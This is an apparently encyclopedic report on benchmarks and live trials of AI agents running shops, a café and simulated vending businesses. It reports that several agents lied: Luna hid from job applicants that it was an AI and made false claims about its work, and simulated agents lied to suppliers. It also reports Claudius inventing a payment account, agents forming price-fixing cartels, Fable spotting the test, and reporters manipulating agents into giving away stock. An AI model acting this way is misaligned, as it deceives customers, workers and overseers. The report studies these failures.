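# Autonomous economic work by general-purpose AI and its measured effects on productivity

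## What counts as autonomous economic work and how it is measured

Autonomous economic work is work that an AI system completes by itself, from instruction to finished result, and that a client or employer would otherwise pay a person to do. The systems that attempt it run on general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data so that one model can draft a contract, reconcile a ledger or write software without being rebuilt for each job. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. OpenAI has long defined its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model likely marks the onset of AGI.

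How much paid work such models can do without supervision and how their use has affected productivity are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. A model may speed up the people who use it even if it cannot finish any job alone, and firms gain no output from a model that could run a whole department until they use it.

### How an agent works

A model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, gives it the goal and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a short structured request to do something such as open a file or click a certain point on the screen. The scaffold executes the request and returns the result, such as a screenshot, the file's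 contents or an error message, and the model uses it to produce the next call. The loop runs until the model reports that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps or spending.

At each step, a model can consider only what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time, and a job of several hundred steps can overflow it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Each round can lose a detail, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an alternative in the company's coding tool Codex, where the model keeps notes that carry over between context windows and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

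*OSWorld 2.0*, by Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab (2026), introduces a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim. It must read a policy guide, fill in an outdated web portal, match receipts in an inbox against charges on a bank's site, and recover the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. One piece of evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

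The benchmark has 108 such tasks, set in ordinary desktop software and 31 self-hosted websites. A skilled person needs a median of 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Graders check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which gives two very different scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmark results, charts the share of tasks that pass every checkpoint. AI companies tend to announce the partial score, which is the average fraction of checkpoints passed.

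OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score of 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at about 75 minutes per task. The times come from simulated delays, and both scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra's score therefore does not mean that the model finishes 73% of office tasks.

In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark. The leaderboard had no entries for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It also listed a second run of Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with a much lower score. The two runs may have used different versions of the benchmark. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, notes that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading.

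| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev, August release, modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |

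Even on the lower run, the share of tasks finished has grown by half since June. OpenAI does give a figure for its newest model on a related test, Agents' Last Exam, which has over a thousand tasks from 55 professional subfields (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

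### From doing a task once to doing it unsupervised

"The model can file an expense claim" might mean that it has done so once, or that it does so reliably, on nearly every claim, including those with a missing receipt. A stronger claim is that the firm pays out on the result without anyone checking it first. A finance director may care only whether the arrangement is profitable after the cost of the model, supervision and mistakes. A system that needs a check on every item can still save money, and so can an unreliable one if its errors cost little. A reliable system can lose money if its rare errors are very expensive.

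Removing the check also exposes the user to damage outside the task. Yuan and colleagues describe one run in which an agent uploaded a code repository as asked, but included a secret access key that someone had left in a settings file. In another, an agent with about 398 MB of free disk space downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Someone who looked only at the requested output might have approved both runs.

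An agent's freedom depends as much on how it is deployed as on the model. At the lowest level, the agent drafts an action, such as a payment, and a person carries it out. At the next level, the agent acts but needs approval for each action or for those above some threshold. At the highest level, it acts without review, and people learn of mistakes from their consequences. Many products fall between the second and third levels. In Codex, for example, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

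Approval can also be automated. Codex has an automatic reviewer that can block an action. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, which consists of tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, adding the reviewer cut the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 22.0% to 4.3%, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.4% to 1.8%. Human approval can amount to no review in practice, as when a manager clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading.

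### Why long tasks are hard

If a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps fail independently, and no error can be repaired, the agent's chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, about 90%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. Over that many steps, 99% accuracy would give a 4% chance of success, and a 50% chance would require about 99.8% accuracy.

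An agent that can repair its errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it repairs a fraction r of them, the chance that a step leaves lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with 99% accuracy that repairs half its errors finishes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it does as well as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. So a model can become much better at long tasks without making fewer errors, if it repairs more of them.

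The agents that Yuan and colleagues tested in mid-2026 devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a task longer than that. Researchers often summarize such a decline as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability such as 50%. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also failed about three-quarters of the short tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to information that the agent had to recover or keep up to date for itself: facts the instructions never mention, conflicting records, and messages that arrive midway.

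The OSWorld scores show that the assumption of independence is also inaccurate. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one task in a thousand, but it completed 44% in its better run. Failures evidently cluster, so the agent passes every checkpoint in some tasks and misses many in others. The formula helps explain why small error rates matter, but it is a poor way to forecast a particular agent's results.

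Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. A model with an 80% success rate has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times. Which measure matters depends on the job. One success is enough when a quick test can pick out the good attempt, as with code that either runs or does not. Succeeding every time matters for work like payroll, which has to be right every month.

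In practice, retries help less than the first formula implies, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The share of tasks Astra solved on all four attempts must lie between 60%, the figure for independent attempts, and 88%.

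### When delegation pays

Suppose a task costs $100 to do by hand. The AI costs $5 per attempt, a person spends $30 worth of time checking the result, and if the AI has failed, someone redoes the task for the full $100. With a success rate of p, the expected cost in dollars is 5 + 30 + 100(1 − p). This is below $100 when p exceeds 35%, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can be worth using.

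If no one checks the output and each undetected error costs $2,000, the expected cost becomes 5 + 2,000(1 − p), and delegation saves money only when the success rate p is above about 95%. Checking is still cheaper than not checking until the success rate passes about 98.4%, when the expected loss from errors falls below the cost of checking for them.

Both results assume that the checker catches every error. If one error in ten slips through at a cost of $2,000, the threshold for delegation with checking rises from 35% to about 78%. A price of $5 for the AI is also not always realistic. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0 at its highest setting. Adding $30 for the check brings the total above $100 before anyone redoes a failure, so delegating this task would never save money, whatever the success rate. According to Steel.dev, Simular, a company that helped build the benchmark,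 reports a cheaper agent that costs $15.70 per task and finishes 28% of tasks. At that price, the break-even success rate would be about 46%.

### From time saved to productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It is different from the time a tool saves, though people often treat the two as interchangeable. Whether output changes depends on how workers use the saved time. For example, a clerk might process 40 insurance claims in a 40-hour week until an AI tool cuts the work to 36 hours. If the clerk goes home early, labour productivity rises by 11% and output per worker stays the same. If the clerk processes more claims instead, both rise by 11%. If the clerk spends the four hours in meetings, neither changes, even though the clerk could accurately report in a survey that AI saves four hours a week.

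A faster clerk does not necessarily increase the firm's output. If each claim then needs a signature from a manager who can handle only 40 a week, claims pile up on the manager's desk and customers don't get their money any sooner. Pass-through is economists' term for the part of a gain on one task that reaches the firm's final output, and here it is zero. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output relative to both capital and labour, so spending on computers counts as a cost.

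### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks and grade them the same way, so they are the cheapest way to compare models and follow their progress. Some take their tasks from paid work and report an automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. But the scaffold can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard scaffold and 99.9% with a different one, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). High scores also don't fully predict how well a model will do in a particular workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of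 benchmark results.

Live trials put an agent in charge of a real operation, with customers who haggle and suppliers who deliver late. They reveal failures that benchmark designers did not anticipate, and they produce a profit or a loss. Most involve one business and one scaffold, often with staff who step in when things go wrong, so it is hard to separate the agent's skill from luck and help. The trials also rarely include a human manager running an identical business for comparison.

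Randomised trials provide the best evidence of cause and effect. They assign people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance, so that other differences average out. Their results apply to the people, tasks and model tested, and the model may be a year old by the time of publication. These trials usually measure a task or a worker, and seldom a firm's output. Where random assignment is impractical, economists use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that adopt AI with the change over the same period at firms that have not yet adopted it. This method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI, which is doubtful when better-run firms adopt first.

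Surveys reach thousands of firms and workers quickly and are the main source of information on who uses AI and for what. They are less reliable for measuring its effects, because someone who says that AI saves five hours a week is estimating how long the work would have taken without it, usually without records.

National statistics cover the output and hours of the whole economy, including failed projects that nobody writes up, but it is hard to use them to separate the effect of AI from the effects of the business cycle, other investment and changes in who is working. A real gain can also be too small to detect. If workers who account for a tenth of all hours became 10% more productive, labour productivity across the economy would rise by roughly 1%. Spread over four years, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, well within normal year-to-year variation.

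## Shops and a café run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has put AI agents in charge of a fridge in an office lunchroom, a boutique and a café. The agents choose the stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, while people carry the boxes and make the coffee. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes Andon's main business as safety-testing AI companies' models before release. The real shops grew out of Vending-Bench, a test the company built around a simulated vending business.

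### Project Vend, phase one

Andon and Anthropic ran the first shop for about a month in the first half of 2025, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It talked to its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. It kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window.

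Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The customers were real, but the supply side was partly staged, so Claudius never had to deal with a supplier who wanted to overcharge it.

The shop lost money. An employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others made similar requests. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and quoted prices without research, so it offered them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free, and continued after a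 customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.

Customers easily talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, and one employee estimated that they made up 99% of its customers. When that employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

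On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon employee who did not exist. It then wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. The next day, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and then returned to normal. Anthropic could not determine what caused the episode.

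Claudius did some things competently. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, adopted a suggestion to take advance orders for special items, and refused requests for dangerous goods. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The company blamed many of the errors on missing tools and on training that made the model too eager to please, and expected better software and models to fix many of the problems.

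### Phase two and its "CEO"

Anthropic tested that prediction in phase two by switching Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewriting its instructions and adding tools. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. Claudius also gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

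Because the changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each one contributed. But Anthropic says one of the most effective was a simple rule that Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but more realistic. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to repeat the mistake with the cubes. Payment links let it collect the money before it ordered anything. It also gained a customer database, a web browser and a tool for setting reminders.

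A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon bought to engrave them in-house. Anthropic thinks adding Clothius worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs.

The supervising agent was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI CEO called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite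 Cash's management.

Cash's messages were also unreliable. One listed revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents spent hours congratulating each other about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their instructions.

Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. A supervising agent is therefore most useful when it has different weaknesses from the agent it supervises, or information that the other lacks.

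People also contributed to the results. Claudius still could not pay for goods itself, so every purchase involved a person. Employees had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement. The fridges were in offices full of curious staff. Anthropic did not mention rent or the cost of running the models in its account of the profits.

Claudius remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed his or her choice. Claudius eventually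 announced that a member of staff named Mihir was the real head of the business, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

### The *Wall Street Journal* machine

Anthropic and Andon then put a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* and let reporters attack the set-ups from both phases. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they talked it into giving away its entire stock and that the business went bankrupt.

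Reporters looking for a story are more persistent than most shoppers, so the result probably overstates how much an ordinary office machine would lose. It is a better guide to what could happen online, where anyone can approach an agent and a trick that works once can spread. In phase two, Claudius had learned to price goods sensibly for customers who dealt with it in good faith. The reporters did not deal with it in good faith, so the newsroom result weakens the most hopeful interpretation of phase two.

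### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon opened a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the brand's name and look, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, commissioned a mural, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras, communicates by email and phone, and pays by card. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. According to Moneywise, customers pick up a telephone receiver and tell Luna what they are buying, and the total appears on an iPad.

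The card gave Luna more freedom than Claudius had. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Its examples are ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and making deals to sell art on consignment. When a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up, Luna asks a "Board". The post replied to sceptics online, one of whom had asked for logs separating the agent's decisions from people's. A description by the agent is a poor substitute for such logs, especially since Luna has made false statements about its work.

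Moneywise reports that Luna routinely overpromised and sometimes lied. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, lists false claims about what Luna had done in the store. It also mentions employee surveillance and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, which it attributes to system errors.

Luna also made more mundane mistakes. Moneywise reports that it scheduled nobody to work on the store's second day and once booked a technician to meet an Andon employee at the shop early on a Sunday, when the employee was not working. The newsletter Ninzaverse, a weaker source, reports that scheduling errors closed the store for three days in a row and that Luna accumulated a large surplus of candles. It also says Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the bathroom, then listed them as merchandise.

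The shop had sales but no profit by mid-August. According to Slashdot's summary, the local news site SFGATE visited in September and found no customers and a business losing money fast. Schäfer also reported losses that month in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

The rent makes it hard for any manager to turn a profit. At $7,500 a month, rent alone would use up the original $100,000 in just over 13 months. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it has to sell $15,000 worth a month, or about $500 a day, just to cover the rent. It also has two full-time employees. Claudius's fridges made money, but Claudius had no such costs, so the boutique's lack of profit is not evidence that the newer model is a worse shopkeeper.

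### How Luna hired and dismissed people

Luna wrote the job advertisements, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. It did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The employees report to Luna, but their contracts are with Andon, which guarantees their pay and legal protections. Andon promises that, "for now", no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

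In August 2026, news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker, apparently the first time an AI manager had done so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the worker's contract. Andon eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

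So people started the process, steered it and made the final decision. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, which he takes as evidence against the fear that AI managers will be ruthless. This evidence is weak because Luna was lenient at least partly by accident. An agent that loses track of its rules could just as easily forget promised leave or an agreed pay rise.

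Reports conflict on how staff feel about having an AI manager. Schäfer describes the employees at Andon Market as satisfied. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes people who called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Andon's shop is a mild test of AI management because the company's guarantees mean that a bad decision by Luna cannot by itself cost anyone their wages.

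### The Stockholm café

Andon opened a café in a residential part of Stockholm in mid-April 2026. The agent, called Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. Fortune reports that it read applications for barista jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The baristas made and served the food and drink and took instructions from Mona over Slack.

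The daily ordering went worse. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of 120 eggs arriving at the café, which had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak displayed the strangest purchases on a "wall of shame". *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* (Nova News) reports that the display also included ten litres of cooking oil. According to PC Gamer, Mona often messaged staff outside their working hours.

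These stories also show how much the baristas checked Mona's work, even though it had no human boss in the building. They caught the plan for the eggs before anyone tried it and rewrote the menu when the bread failed to arrive. A café where robots did the physical work would lack that safeguard unless the robots could raise the same objections.

Early press reports disagreed sharply about the café's finances. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the first two weeks. Distill Intelligence, which tracks company news, lists sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (just under $5,000) and an event that Mona ran at a loss for exposure. Three days before the PYMNTS article, Landymore wrote that the agent was driving the café out of business. By then the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. PBS reported the same sales figure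 and said the agent was struggling to make a profit in a competitive trade.

Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, while Andon points to one-off set-up costs. Gloves, napkins and tomatoes are cheap, so they can hardly explain most of the $16,000. Andon also hoped the café would recover quickly, but it did not do so in the next month. Over its first two months, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café paid suppliers about $15,000 and made about $9,000 in sales, or $1.67 in supplier payments for every dollar of sales, before wages or rent. If the two sales figures count the same things, the café also sold less in its second month than in its first, as expected when the publicity of an opening fades.

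OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then replaced Gemini, but the café still does not make money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (12 November) that it has fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the café's revenue is no more than the cost of its tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

The shortage of customers may be a bigger problem than the token bill. If a typical purchase comes to $10, the café takes in less than $100 on such a day. Token costs of about that size would still be lower than a human manager's pay, but a café with so few customers cannot afford a human or AI manager, or even the barista. Better ordering would not fix this. It is unclear from the November figures whether GPT-5.5 orders more sensibly than Gemini did, or how much of the shortage of customers is Mona's fault,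 since Andon signed the lease before handing the café over.

### Memory, pricing and gullibility

Most of the failures fall into three groups, and newer models have not reduced them equally.

Memory failures have persisted in every trial. Claudius brought back discounts it had abolished, Luna lost track of its attendance policy, and Mona kept buying things the café already had. Hanna Petersson of Andon's technical staff attributes Mona's repeat orders to its limited context window. A larger window would delay the problem but not prevent it, because a shop's history keeps growing.

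Luna's case suggests that storing information is not enough if the agent doesn't look it up. Luna found the policy in its memory when Andon told it to look, but it had not looked on its own during months of late arrivals. The phase-two inventory system avoided this problem by showing Claudius the cost of each item whether or not it asked. A similar system could show Mona the current stock and recent orders before every purchase. Such fixes are simple, but someone has to foresee which facts the agent will need.

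Pricing improved the most. Claudius went from selling below cost to earning a margin on most of its goods. It is unclear how much of this came from the newer models, because the research rule and the cost display were introduced in the same phase. Broader strategy has not improved as much. Neither the boutique nor the café has found enough customers, and both agents have spent money on stock that nobody wanted. An agent can check a price against an invoice in seconds, but it may take months to learn that a neighbourhood doesn't want what a shop sells.

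Claudius also became somewhat less gullible between the two phases, at least about discounts, but better instructions and bored customers contributed to the change. The onion contract, the false election result and the newsroom giveaway all happened after the first upgrade. Anthropic attributes this gullibility to training for helpfulness, which leads a model to treat a customer as a friend who needs a favour. If so, a more capable model will not necessarily be harder to exploit unless its developer also trains it to recognise when someone is taking advantage of it.

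Luna's false statements don't fit any of these groups. Luna hid that it was an AI to improve its chances of hiring someone, which was an effective way to pursue its goal, and a more capable agent might hide this more often.

### Publicity stunts or safety tests?

Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise the company behind it, and concedes that his own article, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, helps it do so. Andon does have something to sell. According to *When Your Boss Is a Bot* in The Northern Voices, the company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator gives its mission as building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026 Andon announced that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot.

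Publicity also distorts the results. It inflates early sales by bringing in visitors who are more interested in seeing an AI shop than in its goods, and it attracts people who hope to trick the agent. Willison objects that the experiments waste outsiders' time, since suppliers and officials who have to deal with Mona's mistakes get nothing in return.

A more basic weakness, common to most live trials, is that Andon has only one boutique and one café, with no comparable human-run business for either. Many new cafés lose money in their first months even under experienced owners, so the losses alone don't prove bad management. A fairer test would be to open a dozen similar kiosks and randomly assign each a human or an AI manager.

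Andon replies that the shops are safety tests, which it does not intend to grow into a chain, and that they are meant to expose how agents fail while the stakes are low and someone is watching. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the company wants to see which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. This is a good answer where failures are concerned, because one shop is enough to establish, without a human comparison, that an agent can forget its own staff policy or hide from applicants that it is an AI. However, the losses in San Francisco and Stockholm are only weak evidence that an AI cannot manage a shop as well as a person for less money, and the profits from Anthropic's rent-free fridges are equally weak evidence that it can.

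## AI agents running businesses in simulation and online

Andon has only one boutique and one café, so it cannot tell whether poor results are due to the manager or the location. In a simulation, every model can run the same business several times under the same conditions, but software plays the customers and suppliers. In Andon's simulations, the best models turn $500 into more than $15,000 in a year, but in its latest trial with real money, all 15 businesses made a loss.

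### Vending-Bench 2

In Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version of the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model broke down in some runs, misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

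Under the current rules, set out in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

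Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Some suppliers overcharge or try to change a deal after making it. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, excluding the value of unsold stock, averaged over five or six runs. The agent knows from the start how it will be scored.

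Andon also has a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. The table combines its results with those of models running alone.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
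| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon gives for Astra's score. The balances also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts at $810 a run for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. When that cost and the starting money are subtracted, Astra earns about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800, so the cheaper model does almost as well. Both earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon has estimated a good strategy could make.

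Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on the full leaderboard. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on Andon's findings, reports that Fable recognized the test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. This was partly right, since Andon had built such events into the test. Fable placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon thinks Fable's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score. Even so, the score is a doubtful guide to how Fable would run a machine it treated as real.

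Some of the simulated profit also came from lying. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, asked to pay $1.00 and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. Sol also kept goods it had never paid for. GPT-6 Astra made more than any of these three models without lying.

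### Price-fixing in the Arena

Agents in the Arena can email and trade with each other, but Andon scores each one separately. Andon said in a talk hosted by AI Engineer (2026) that it creates incentives to misbehave without pushing the model into any particular behaviour.

The agents soon began fixing prices. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. In a later simulated contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch account, reports that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

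Undercutting the other machines cost Sol one cent of a 65-cent margin. If the three machines had been splitting sales equally and every passer-by then chose the cheapest, Sol's sales would triple. Its rivals could respond by cutting their own prices, which is why such agreements tend to collapse unless the members can punish cheating.

Newer models do not always collude more than older ones. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. In the four games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, no model colluded. All three ended with less money than when they played alone, and Sol's balance was 27% lower. Competition in these games is still mild, because every machine has a steady stream of customers from the first day.

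### Make Me a Million-Bench

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test with real customers in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion, Andon's platform for autonomous companies. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

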